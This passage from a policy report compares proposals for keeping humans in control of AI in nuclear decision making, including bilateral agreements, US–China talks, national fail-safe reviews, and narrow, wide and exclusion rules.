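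Britain and France could repair some of the damage by proposing a resolution that includes the sentence from the working paper and a line on better warning. Russia and China would then have to vote on the wide rule itself. The United States might not join them, since it opposed even the general resolution on military AI. If Britain and France refused to put their own wording to a vote, other governments could fairly conclude that the two countries want human control to remain a national policy they can change at will.

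### Whether it looks like a bloc position

In the first paragraph of the working paper, the three states condemn Russia's "unprovoked and unlawful war of aggression against Ukraine" and its "irresponsible and dangerous" nuclear rhetoric. The criticism was fair, and omitting it five months into the invasion would have been strange. But no Russian diplomat could endorse that document, whatever Moscow thought of the sentence on human control two pages later.

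The Future of Life Institute's *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain* (2025), by contrast, calls for all five to drive the initiative, "without excluding any". The institute wrote it with the Strategic Foresight Group in Mumbai after three years of meetings among experts from the five. The brief also reports that the official talks among the five did not cover AI and nuclear weapons, so in early 2025 an initiative that needed all five would have had to wait for them to start discussing the subject.

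The three states can make it easier for others to join. They could reissue the one sentence by itself, without the paragraph on Ukraine or the word "responsible", as a declaration open to any state. South Korea, which hosted the summit that adopted the sentence, could collect the endorsements. Pakistan has already endorsed the same words and could help present the declaration. Its involvement would make the text look much less like a NATO product to China, though it would probably also make the text less appealing to India.

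## The case for bilateral and trilateral agreements

A declaration by France, the United Kingdom and the United States can set an example, but it gives Russia and China nothing in return for following it. Rivals who negotiate can each make their promise depend on the other's. China might keep AI out of part of its missile warning system because the United States had agreed to do the same, and either could return to its old practice if the other did.

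Two or three governments can also tailor a rule to how a war between them would probably start. India and Pakistan have to worry about a missile that lands before anyone has identified it. Russia and the United States each keep the option of launching a large force on warning, so a false alarm is especially dangerous between them. A text that 193 governments negotiate has to cover all such cases, and is usually too general to change any of them.

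Outsiders cannot block a bilateral or trilateral agreement. Russia could object to a sentence at the NPT conference, but it has no say over what Washington and Beijing promise each other. Those two governments seem to prefer small meetings. Both stayed out of the A Coruña declaration on military AI in February 2026, although China sent a senior arms control official to the summit, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. Three months later, their presidents agreed to open bilateral AI talks. Another possible explanation is that they would have to commit to less in private talks than in a published text with 45 signatories.

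Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, suggests that nuclear-armed rivals may now find AI easier to negotiate over than warheads. It argues that an agreement made now would stay relevant for years because armed forces absorb new technology slowly, despite the usual objection that AI changes too fast for any agreement to keep up. Private companies also developed much of the technology, so its testing standards are partly public and negotiators can cite them without describing a secret programme. This last point is convincing for language models but less so for missile-warning software, much of which contractors build in secret.

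### What two Cold War agreements had in common

In September 1971 the American and Soviet foreign ministers signed an agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war by accident. Negotiators drafted it alongside the first talks on limiting strategic arms, which produced no limits on missiles until eight months later. Each side promised to maintain and improve its own safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use, "as it deems necessary". Each also promised to tell the other immediately about certain events that could lead to nuclear war: a possible accidental detonation, unidentified objects on its warning systems, or signs of interference with those systems or their communications.

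The clause on interference is 55 years old, but it covers many current concerns about AI. If an autonomous hacking tool broke into an American warning network today, and officials thought the intrusion could lead to war with Russia, the agreement would require the United States to notify Russia. The United States and China have no equivalent agreement.

The second agreement, from May 1988, requires at least 24 hours' notice of any launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. The notice gives the planned date, the launch area and the area where the warheads should land. The two governments send these notices through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which they had set up the year before. In 2023, when Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' strategic weapons, it said it would keep sending the notices. Russia and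 China have had a similar arrangement since 2009.

Neither agreement required either side to give up weapons, so the two sides did not have to settle whose arsenal was too large. Both protected the government giving information as well as the one receiving it, since a country testing a missile does not want the test mistaken for an attack. Both took effect on signature, without a vote in the US Senate, and applied to events that a duty officer could recognise and report, such as a launch or an unexplained object on a radar screen.

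A rule on AI in nuclear decision making would not limit arsenals, and each side would be safer if the other's officers did not trust a faulty alarm. But satellites can't detect new software in a command post the way they detect a missile launch, so notifications are the easier place to start. Two governments could agree to report when an AI tool malfunctions in or near a warning system, the same kind of promise the United States and the Soviet Union made in 1971.

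### The Biden–Xi statement

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024. Both governments reported afterwards that the presidents had affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The two countries had never made such a statement together.

The statement followed about a year of contacts. When Biden and Xi met in California in November 2023, they agreed to open government talks on AI. Officials held one session in Geneva in May 2024 and issued no joint text. Meanwhile, American diplomats were publicly urging China to match the promise the three NATO nuclear states had made. Neither government has published an account of the bargaining, so it is unclear who proposed the wording or whether China received anything in return.

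The Lima sentence states the narrow rule and does not mention AI. In it, the presidents affirmed the need for control but did not define control or promise to maintain it. They addressed military AI separately, saying that countries needed to consider its risks carefully as they developed it. They signed nothing and scheduled no meeting to work out the details.

China agreed to a sentence in the bilateral talks, but a year later it abstained in the General Assembly on Mexico's resolution, which cited that sentence.

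### US–China talks since Lima

Biden left office nine weeks after the Lima meeting, and the talks lapsed. When Donald Trump met Xi in South Korea in October 2025, China raised AI as a general area for cooperation. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) reported the following May that the two had not discussed it in depth and that no talks had followed.

The channel reopened that month in Beijing, where Trump and Xi agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). Officials held the first session in September, during a round of trade negotiations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). Later that month, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.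 Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) put the next round in November.

A week before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would use the dialogue to share methods of testing AI models and create a direct line for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A search in early December found no report that the November round had taken place.

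The presidents did discuss AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, but the two governments described the conversation differently.

| Meeting | Whose account | Human role | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Both governments | "Human control" | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Washington, September 2026 | China | AI "must be kept under human control" | AI in general |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Bessent | Humans "should always be involved" | Military decisions that use AI |
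| Shenzhen, November 2026 | China | AI "always remains under human control" | AI in general |

Bessent said on television the next day that the presidents had agreed humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). SI, short for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. He added that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". Taken literally, his first phrase means that AI makes the decision and a human is involved in some way, which is close to the reverse of the Lima sentence. He was speaking without a script and probably meant something stricter.

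China's readout, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions neither military nor nuclear decisions and attributes the line about human control to Xi alone. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. The Lima sentence therefore remains the only wording on nuclear use that both governments have published.

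Part of the problem is that neither negotiator runs a nuclear command system. Bessent's counterpart is He Lifeng, the vice premier who handles trade. Their dialogue might produce a useful incident line, but it is poorly suited to discussing which tasks a missile-warning officer may leave to software. CNAS wants working-level experts to take over the discussion of AI in nuclear operations, but nothing public suggests that they have.

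Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, argues that people should judge these talks as confidence-building measures. Such measures do not restrain either country's AI or change the balance between the two countries, and they cannot be enforced. By that standard, a working incident line would be a success, though it would not put any use of AI off limits.

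Nuclear talks between the United States and China have fared worse, with no formal meeting on arms control since November 2023. The Arms Control Association reports that officials met quietly on the sidelines of larger gatherings in 2026, but to discuss American allegations that China had resumed nuclear testing. Trump told Fox News in November that when he asks China to stop building weapons, China asks the United States to cut 2,000 of its own. No American president is likely to agree to that, so a rule on AI has a better chance if it is negotiated separately.

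### The Brookings proposals

*Advancing human control of military AI*, published by Brookings in September 2026, sets out what an American expert, Melanie Sisson of Brookings, and a Chinese expert, Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, would like their governments to agree on. Both took part in an unofficial dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019.

Both papers discuss AI attacks on a rival's nuclear command system, a danger that the UN and NPT texts treat only in passing. An autonomous hacking program could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control. The government under attack might then have minutes to decide whether its rival had ordered the intrusion.

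Sisson proposes that only humans be allowed to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). Jiang wants explicit red lines to stop AI from deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons or to attack nuclear command systems. He would add protections for energy, finance and healthcare.

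As AsiaOne describes them, neither proposal rules out a human-ordered attack on nuclear command. This is a large gap, because an officer who sees their country's warning network failing cannot tell whether a person or a program started the attack, and may assume the worst either way. A ban on all such attacks would be safer but much harder to agree on, since both militaries presumably want to keep the option. A ban on only autonomous attacks would at least remove the ones that nobody intended.

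Jiang also asks for a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two governments cannot use the same phrase for different levels of automation. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue has started this work. Brookings' *glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) puts American and Chinese definitions side by side, so negotiators can see where they differ without having to agree on one.

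His third idea is a military hotline for AI incidents. One government could use it, before the other retaliated, to say that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. The existing military hotline has a discouraging record. Chinese officials refused to answer American calls about the "spy balloon" in February 2023. Carla Freeman, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, writes that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the United States until the top leadership has decided on a response, which can take days.

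A hotline that depends on a general answering the phone would probably fail in the same way. The American and Russian risk reduction centres suggest a better design. Their staff work around the clock and exchange messages in formats the governments agreed on in advance, so a junior officer can send a notice without making a policy decision. China already exchanges launch notices with Russia, so it can evidently handle this kind of routine exchange.

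Neither government has publicly endorsed any of the proposals.

### What the three presidents agreed in Shenzhen

Xi also hosted Trump and Vladimir Putin on 19 November, at the three countries' first summit. The *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (Xinhua, 2026) has four numbered points. The first three deal with UN reform, fuel supplies and the immunity of state officials from international courts. In the fourth, the presidents repeat the 1985 Reagan–Gorbachev sentence about nuclear war and promise "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

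The declaration does not mention AI. It gives no date, agenda or level for the dialogue, and does not refer to arms reductions, New START or launch notifications. At his news conference, Putin said the declaration set no ambitious goals and nobody would be forced to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the three countries would keep coordinating at working level.

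In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's nuclear moment* (2026), published the day before the summit, Isabelle Williams hoped for a commitment by all three leaders to meaningful human control over nuclear use, senior-level channels on AI and nuclear risk, and talks on giving notice of American and Chinese missile tests. Williams advised modest expectations and said clear instructions from the leaders to begin sustained dialogues would be significant. The presidents promised a dialogue but published no such instructions.

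The omission of AI may not mean much, since the nuclear passage is only two sentences long and officials could put human control on the agenda of the new dialogue without another summit. All three governments have made some statement in favour of human control. If they still leave it off the agenda, that will be more significant than its absence from the declaration. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

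### Why US–Russian channels closed

The United States and Russia had the most developed arrangements for managing nuclear risk, and the war in Ukraine stopped most of them. The United States ended the strategic stability dialogue after the invasion in 2022. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Russia has since set a change in American support for Ukraine as a condition for further progress on reducing nuclear risks. An American president who wanted a Russian promise on AI might therefore have to make a concession on the war to get it.

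New START expired in February 2026. Perry World House blames Russia's war in Ukraine and American doubts about whether the US arsenal was still large enough, given China's build-up. The treaty had limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It had also allowed up to 18 inspections a year, required regular data exchanges and set up a joint commission to settle disputes.

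Much of this had stopped before the treaty ended. The pandemic halted inspections in March 2020 and they never resumed, and Russia stopped exchanging data in 2023. The end of the treaty removed the legal limits on the two arsenals and the legal basis for restarting inspections. It also ended each side's promise not to interfere with the satellites the other used to monitor compliance. That promise may be the most relevant loss for AI, since a rule against autonomous attacks on warning satellites could have built on it.

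The 1971 and 1988 agreements and the hotline remain in place, so in one respect the United States is better prepared for an accident with Russia than with China, even though its political relations with Russia have been worse. The 1971 text provides for talks on amending it. The two governments could agree that "interference" includes interference by autonomous software, without negotiating a new treaty or settling anything about Ukraine. Russia has refused larger steps on similar grounds before, so this might not work, but trying would take little effort.

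Adding China would make the bargaining harder. Perry World House doubts that anyone can adapt the Cold War model of arms control to three nuclear peers. Separate American agreements with Russia and China, each containing the same sentence about human control, would avoid that problem. A dispute over Taiwan would then not end the agreement with Russia.

### India and Pakistan

India has publicly accepted the narrow rule and Pakistan the wide one, but the two have never made a joint statement. They could make one through any of several older agreements between them.

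| Agreement | What it requires | What an AI rule could add |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attack agreement, 1988 | Neither attacks the other's nuclear installations; they exchange lists of them every 1 January | No autonomous cyberattack on nuclear command systems |
| Missile test notification, 2005 | At least three days' notice of ballistic missile tests | Notice of tests that involve autonomous systems |
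| Nuclear accidents agreement, 2007 | Immediate notice of a nuclear weapons accident that could cause fallout or war | Notice of serious software failures in warning or command systems |

The agreement on accidents is the most natural place for an AI rule. Like the US–Soviet text of 1971, it commits each government to improve its own safeguards, so the two governments could add a sentence stating that these safeguards include human control. They would first need to clarify its legal status. The agreement ran for five years at a time, and they renewed it in 2012 and 2017, but it is less clear whether they did so in 2022.

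These arrangements have lasted better than most other parts of the relationship between India and Pakistan. Weeks before the fighting in May 2025, Pakistan said it might suspend all its bilateral agreements with India. The two armies still used their hotline to end the fighting, and the governments exchanged their lists of nuclear installations as usual the following January.

The 2005 agreement has a serious gap, however, because it does not cover cruise missiles such as the BrahMos, which India fired in 2025. In March 2022 India accidentally launched an unarmed BrahMos into Pakistan and acknowledged it publicly only two days later. Pakistan complained that India had not used the channels available for such incidents. Software used to classify incoming missiles would have had to classify this one within minutes, without any word from India.

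India also has to consider China. A promise to Pakistan to keep humans in charge of warning and launch would cover India's whole command system, including the part that faces China, but Pakistan could not commit China to the same limits. India can still make this narrow promise because it is already Indian policy, but it would probably want China to join any agreement that set stricter limits on its command system. A promise not to let autonomous software attack Pakistan's command network avoids this problem because it restricts only what India does to Pakistan.

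### Statements that depend on the leaders

A statement that two presidents approve in a meeting can lose its force when one of them leaves office. The Lima statement is a fair example. The Trump administration never repudiated it and told NPT members in 2026 that it would keep a human in the loop. But for a year and a half, the two governments did nothing to work out what the statement required.

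The same could happen to the understandings reached in Shenzhen. Trump's party had just lost control of Congress, and Charles Schumer, the leader of the Senate Democrats, called the three-way summit "a historic embarrassment". A Democratic successor may not want to defend anything that came out of it.

The 1971 agreement outlasted the Soviet Union, partly because its text was binding and had no end date. The 1988 agreement also helped by giving officials regular work. Staff at the risk reduction centres exchange notices even when their presidents are not on speaking terms. Supporters of an AI rule could follow this example by putting the Lima sentence into an exchange of letters and naming an office on each side to answer questions about it. Those offices could meet once a year, even if the next summit fell through.

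### The states left out

An agreement between two countries gives the others no say, though a nuclear war would harm them too. After Shenzhen, Jonathan Eyal of the Royal United Services Institute in London said that "the big powers dictate, the small powers suffer". He was referring to the passage on international courts, but states without nuclear weapons could say the same about a private agreement on AI.

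A commentary in Breaking Defense (2025) suggests that Trump and Xi extend the Lima statement to the other nuclear powers and tell their governments to work out how to implement and verify it. Extending the statement should be fairly easy, because most of those powers have already made similar ones.

Some agreements can reasonably stay between two countries. A notice about a malfunctioning program in an American warning system is most useful to the government whose missiles the system monitors, and other states lose nothing when the United States sends it. But if the United States and China agreed on a definition of human control, other governments would come under pressure to accept it. The two countries could publish a draft and invite comments at the 2028 NPT session before finalizing it.

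## The case against negotiating limits now

Supporters of every route described so far, from a General Assembly resolution to a private agreement between two presidents, think governments should start negotiating limits on AI in nuclear decision making soon. Some officials and analysts would rather wait, and a few oppose negotiating at all. They make four arguments, and a reader can accept one and reject the others.

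### Better warning and more time

General Anthony Cotton made the best-known military case for AI in nuclear command while he ran US Strategic Command. He told a conference in October 2024 that AI would help staff cope with an overwhelming flow of sensor data and give leaders more "decision space", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI ‘Will Enhance’ Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss*.

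Saving even a few minutes would matter. If software cut three minutes from the time it takes to assess a warning, a president who would have had nine minutes to choose a response would have 12. The War Zone's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* adds that many responses are possible only within a certain window, so a faster assessment could also leave the president with more options.

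Better warning systems could also expose false alarms. In 1983 the Soviet Oko satellites mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for American missiles, and the duty officer reported a malfunction largely on instinct. Software that recognised the reflection would have been a better safeguard than his instinct. A government that promises to keep machine learning out of missile warning may give up software that would catch the next such error.

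This is probably the best of the four arguments, but so far it is a forecast. Cotton was describing what AI could do, and he also asked for research into cascading errors, unexpected behaviour and AI that enters nuclear decisions indirectly. Extra minutes also help little if the assessment is wrong. Rechecking the software's conclusions uses up some of the time it saved, but if officers skip that step, the president has longer to consider a warning that nobody has checked.

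Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general who led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, worries about the same uses that Cotton recommends. In *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration* (2026), he said that the most serious risks may come from AI that speeds up decisions and shapes what commanders believe, more than from AI with direct authority over weapons.

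The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* expects better early warning to be stabilising, but warns that AI could also help a country track its rival's nuclear forces. If the rival doubted that it could still retaliate after a first strike, it might build more weapons. It might also plan to launch sooner, which would leave it less time to decide.

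The officials who make this argument accept some limits. When critics accused Cotton of wanting AI to decide on nuclear war, he replied, "That's absolutely not what I said", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *STRATCOM Boss*. France, the United Kingdom and the United States went further in France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), where they restated the wide rule right after complaining that Mexico's resolution neglected the benefits of AI. They evidently think the rule is compatible with those benefits.

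The benefits are therefore mainly an argument against an exclusion rule. Negotiators could answer much of that objection by allowing AI to add a check on a warning but not to replace one that people already make.

### Keeping options open while the technology is new

Governments seldom limit a technology before any of them has it. Justin Key Canfil, a political scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, has studied why. Perry World House cites his 2026 article *The Opacity Trap* on states' desire to stay flexible while they are still adopting a new technology.

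Canfil (2019), in *Controlling Tomorrow*, a working paper he revised in 2026, attributes the delay in negotiating limits more to secrecy than to the usual explanation, that nobody can foresee the harm. A state with an early lead hides its work to keep others from copying it. Secrecy also makes it hard for states to judge who is ahead, so the leader does not know how quickly its rivals are catching up. While it thinks its lead is safe, it has little reason to bargain the lead away. By the time it learns otherwise, the technology is usually emerging or already in service, and the leader is stuck in a competition it cannot win.

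Canfil sets this out in a mathematical model in which states learn about each other's progress over time. He supports it with data on early agreements since 1850 and two little-known cases, weather weapons and deep-sea launch systems. States did eventually restrict both, with a 1971 treaty banning nuclear weapons on the seabed and a 1977 convention banning hostile manipulation of the environment. By then, the United States had already seeded clouds over Southeast Asia during the Vietnam War.

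A nuclear commander who does not know whether language models will be useful for drafting options in 2032 has a reason not to give them up in 2027. Negotiators could also write limits that address the wrong danger. Negotiators writing a rule in 2018 would probably have had image classifiers in mind, and few would have thought about chatbots.

But Canfil is explaining why states wait, not recommending it. In his account, waiting is how the leading state gets stuck. Early limits appeal to the unusual government that suspects its lead will be short, and some people in Washington should have that suspicion. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) oppose any such agreement in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, but they cite estimates that the West's hold on key inputs, such as advanced chips and the tools to make them, has a half-life of five to ten years. They disclose that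 the AI model Claude largely wrote the section containing this figure, so the figure deserves some caution. If the estimate is roughly right, the United States could expect better terms now than in the 2030s.

Waiting could also make limits harder to implement. Richard Correll, Cotton's successor, calls the current renewal of US nuclear forces a "once every 70-year period of modernization", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New STRATCOM Boss Stresses Deterrence in ‘Tech-Saturated’ World*. As part of that renewal, the Pentagon is designing new command systems. Engineers would change a specification if states agreed on a limit before those systems entered service, but might have to remove software from a working network if the limit came later.

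Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that AI companies can alter global security faster than governments can design regulations.

Perry World House argues that this speed need not make an agreement obsolete within months, because armed forces take years to build a technology into their training, doctrine and routines. That is convincing for the systems that detect missiles and carry launch orders, because the Pentagon has to certify them. It is less convincing for intelligence work. An analyst can start using a language model in an afternoon, and its summaries could reach a nuclear commander before the military has updated its training or doctrine.

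A rule about what a person must do is likely to last longer than a list of forbidden AI models. If two governments want a list anyway, they can agree to review it every few years.

### Fear of central control

The United States voted for a General Assembly resolution on military AI in 2024 and against a similar one in 2025. In its *Explanation of vote*, the US delegation said the text risked leading to a global regime with "centralized control over a critical technology" and over American "warfighters". It called any attempt to determine the future of AI at the UN a gross violation of national sovereignty that would stifle innovation. A few days earlier, in the United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025), the delegation had told the First Committee that efforts to control AI through global bodies were "counterproductive". Klare (2025),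 in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, links the change of vote to President Trump's aim for the United States to dominate AI.

The resolution set up only a three-day meeting and a summary of it, far short of a global regime. The fear of such a regime is more reasonable as a prediction, since UN meetings can lead to expert groups, which can propose rules. The United States is also not the only sceptic. On 25 November 2026, a different UN committee voted on a draft affirming the UN's role in discussions of non-military AI. It passed by only 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, after objections from the United States and the European Union, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026).

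Dodge and Hochberg make a harsher version of this argument, which applies to agreements in any forum. They expect China to sign limits on AI and then ignore them, while American officials and courts would enforce them in the United States. They cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet record on arms control as precedents. They want the United States to develop AI as fast as it can and, without any negotiation, deny its rivals chips, chipmaking tools and access to advanced models.

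Most of their argument is about agreements to limit AI itself. They point out that the same model can write a legal brief and help with a cyberattack, so inspectors have nothing to count. That is a good reason not to cap AI models by treaty. But a rule on nuclear decision making would restrict only how the military used a model in those decisions. Companies could still train and sell any model they liked.

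The objection that states would cheat is harder to answer, because they have no easy way to check each other's software. How much this matters depends on what a state would gain by cheating. A government that secretly let a machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons would run a greater risk of starting a war by accident, and the machine could not deter rivals who did not know about it. Secretly using AI to plan strikes faster than a rival, however, might give a government a real advantage. Cheating is therefore a small worry under the narrow rule but a larger one under the other two.

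The official American objection is also narrower than it sounds. In the same statement, the United States said it welcomed engagement with other countries on military AI "outside the UN". Trump and Xi have since opened their own talks on AI. A promise between two governments, from which either can withdraw, does not give anyone central control.

The United States may have had reasons besides sovereignty for its votes. The Observer Research Foundation, a think tank in New Delhi, interprets the votes against Mexico's nuclear resolution as an attempt by major nuclear-armed states to avoid future commitments that could constrain their strategy. If that is right, some governments would also resist precise limits in a small private meeting.

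### National safeguards first

A government can make its own nuclear command system safer without other states' agreement. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington research and advocacy group, wants every nuclear-armed state to do this through regular fail-safe reviews, in which independent experts examine the entire nuclear weapon system. NTI's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews* stresses that such a review, unlike arms control, requires no negotiation.

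The term comes from engineering. Berghofer (2025), in *Guarding the unthinkable*, a policy brief for the European Leadership Network, traces its nuclear use to a 1958 US Air Force memorandum about bombers on alert. Once in the air, the bombers would continue to their targets only if they received a specific instruction, so a communications failure would stop the attack.

A review covers the weapons, the command and communications systems, the supporting infrastructure and the people who run them. Reviewers might ask whether a safety switch would still prevent a detonation if another part failed, whether any one person could complete a launch alone, and whether a false warning could reach the president.

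The United States is the only country known to have carried out comprehensive reviews of this kind. It has done two, both required by Congress. In the first, from 1990 to 1992, an independent commission assessed how well the command system prevented unauthorised use and carried out authorised orders, and looked for ways to strengthen the safeguards. Berghofer credits this review with at least one concrete result, the coded control devices that the US Navy added to its submarines' Trident missiles in the late 1990s.

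Congress ordered the second review in 2022 because of new threats in cyberspace, space and information warfare, and the reviewers finished it in 2024. In October 2025, Berghofer assumed that Congress had not yet heard the results, but NTI, which worked with Congress on the mandate, reports that Congress has heard them.

NTI now wants reviews designed with AI in mind. Isabelle Williams, who leads this work, writes that earlier reviewers could assume that systems would behave largely as designed, that engineers could test them adequately, and that human judgement would remain central. AI puts all three assumptions in doubt. A deep-learning model can fail on inputs unlike its training data, an update can invalidate earlier tests, and an officer may still make the decision but see only the information the software selected.

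Williams also wants governments to find out where AI is already in use, including in tools outside the command system that influence how leaders interpret a crisis. Reviewers would need to understand both nuclear operations and advanced AI models, but few nuclear officials or model developers understand both.

A good national review could do things that no diplomatic text can. Reviewers could require a warning centre to show officers the raw radar data beside the software's conclusion, then plant errors in exercises to see how often the officers notice. They could read classified designs that the United States would never show to Russia. They could start next year, whereas the next NPT Review Conference is in 2031. But national action can be slow too. The new controls on Trident missiles came about five years after the first review ended.

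The main weakness of national safeguards is that a rival cannot see them. In August 2024 Cotton told reporters that his command had nothing like the automated launch computer in the film *WarGames*, but that whether Beijing and Moscow understood this was another question, according to The Washington Times (2024). If the Pentagon removed an unreliable warning program after an American review, Russian planners who did not know about the removal would keep preparing for a mistaken American launch. A later president could also restore the program without telling anyone.

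Governments could publish more about their nuclear safeguards, as France already does. Its Defence Code sets out who is responsible for what, and separates the people who keep the weapons secure from those who would carry out an order to use them. Berghofer sees this as evidence that a state can describe its safeguards without giving away secrets. Britain has no comparable single document. Rivals could ask questions about what a government published, but they would still have to take the answers on trust.

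The groups that promote these reviews want diplomacy alongside them. The Asia-Pacific Leadership Network (2026), NTI and three partner organisations called on all nuclear-armed states to act immediately, and on the five recognised nuclear-weapon states to issue a joint statement supporting fail-safe measures. In a slightly stronger version, each of the five would promise to complete an AI-informed review by a set date and tell the others when it had done so, without having to reveal the findings. The 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union is a close precedent.

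### Which rules the arguments count against

| Argument | Narrow rule | Wide rule | Exclusion rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI gives better warning and more time | No objection | Weak, unless human checks cost too much time | Strong where the banned tool would improve warning |
| States do not yet know which uses they will want | Weak, since no government has asked to let a machine decide | Moderate | Strong |
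| International rules lead to central control | Only if the UN makes the rule | Only if the UN makes the rule | Only if the UN makes the rule |
| Rivals would cheat | Applies, but a cheat gains little | Moderate | Strong where the banned tool gives an advantage |
| National safeguards are quicker and more detailed | Little, since most nuclear-armed states already have this policy | A reason to do national work first | A reason to do national work first |

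Only the objections about central control and cheating apply to any rule, narrow or broad. The American government's objection to central control would no longer apply if the talks took place outside the UN. Dodge and Hochberg would still refuse, because they distrust any agreement on AI with China. But a government could accept every other argument in the table and still sign the narrow rule with a rival. It would have better reasons to hesitate over a ban on a particular kind of AI, especially in missile warning.

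## Which uses of AI should be ruled out

Governments that decide to negotiate still have to choose a rule. The narrow, wide and exclusion rules can sound alike in a speech, but they lead to different decisions about particular systems.

### Four systems under three rules

The clearest use to rule out is software that launches nuclear weapons by itself if an attack kills the country's leaders. A government might want such software because it fears its leaders would die before they could give an order. *Fractional Orbital Bombardment Systems* (2026), a technical paper on weapons that strike from orbit, warns that an attack with less than ten minutes' warning could stop the United States from moving its president to safety or ordering a reply. An attacker might keep the warning that short by disguising the weapon as an ordinary satellite launch. An automatic reply might also deter attacks better.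 Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, cites experimental work by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that a nuclear threat can be more believable when humans have less control over carrying it out.

The narrow rule forbids this software, though a government could claim that its leaders made the decision when they switched the system on. The wide rule closes that loophole because it also requires a person to control the launch. A ban on deep learning might not cover the system, since a few lines of ordinary code could trigger a launch when communications fail. The Soviet Union built a similar system, Perimeter, in the 1980s without deep learning. By most accounts, its designers left the last step to officers in a bunker.

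A model that ranks response options for a president is harder to judge. Suppose planners have prepared 12 options and the model shows the president the three it ranks highest. The president still decides, so the narrow rule allows it, but software has determined which nine the president never sees. In the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Daryl Kimball warns that lists of options made by machines may leave out creative solutions. Under the wide rule, officers would have to control what goes on the list.

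The narrow rule would let a classifier that reports incoming missiles send its reports straight to the president. The wide rule would require an officer to assess them first. An exclusion rule would remove the classifier if it used deep learning but leave older rule-based software in place.

The last system predicts which missile parts will soon need maintenance. Herbert Lin, a Stanford researcher, counts this among the likely benefits of AI (Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*). A bad forecast could leave a missile out of service, but engineers have days to notice the error, and it would not lead anyone to launch a weapon.

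The table assumes an exclusion rule that bans deep learning from warning, decision support and launch.

| System | Narrow rule | Wide rule | Exclusion rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic launch if an attack kills the leaders | Forbidden, unless switching it on counts as the decision | Forbidden | Forbidden only if it uses deep learning |
| Model that ranks options for a president | Allowed | Allowed if officers control the list | Forbidden |
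| Classifier that reports incoming missiles | Allowed | Allowed if an officer assesses each report | Forbidden if it uses deep learning |
| Tool that predicts missile maintenance | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

A state could obey an exclusion rule and still build an automatic launcher. An exclusion rule is therefore not just a stricter version of the narrow and wide rules, and it needs one of them alongside it.

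Few people would defend the automatic launcher or object to the maintenance tool. In *AI and Nuclear Weapons*, a talk to the Pugwash movement of scientists, Lin (2025) said that many nuclear uses of AI are harmless or even strengthen human control, but that a narrow set should be avoided "at all costs". The main disagreement is over the two systems in the middle rows.

### A surveillance system outside the nuclear chain

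Some systems outside the nuclear command system can still affect a nuclear decision. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes the Maven Smart System, a tool for conventional warfare that US forces reportedly used in the war against Iran to get targeting information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. A similar system watching a rival's army could report that mobile nuclear missiles had left their bases, and an analyst could include this in a summary for STRATCOM.

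The narrow rule would not apply. An exclusion rule written for "NC3" would not cover the system either, because the system belongs to another part of the military. The wide rule covers actions "critical to informing" a decision. This report might well be critical, but nobody could have known that when engineers built the software.

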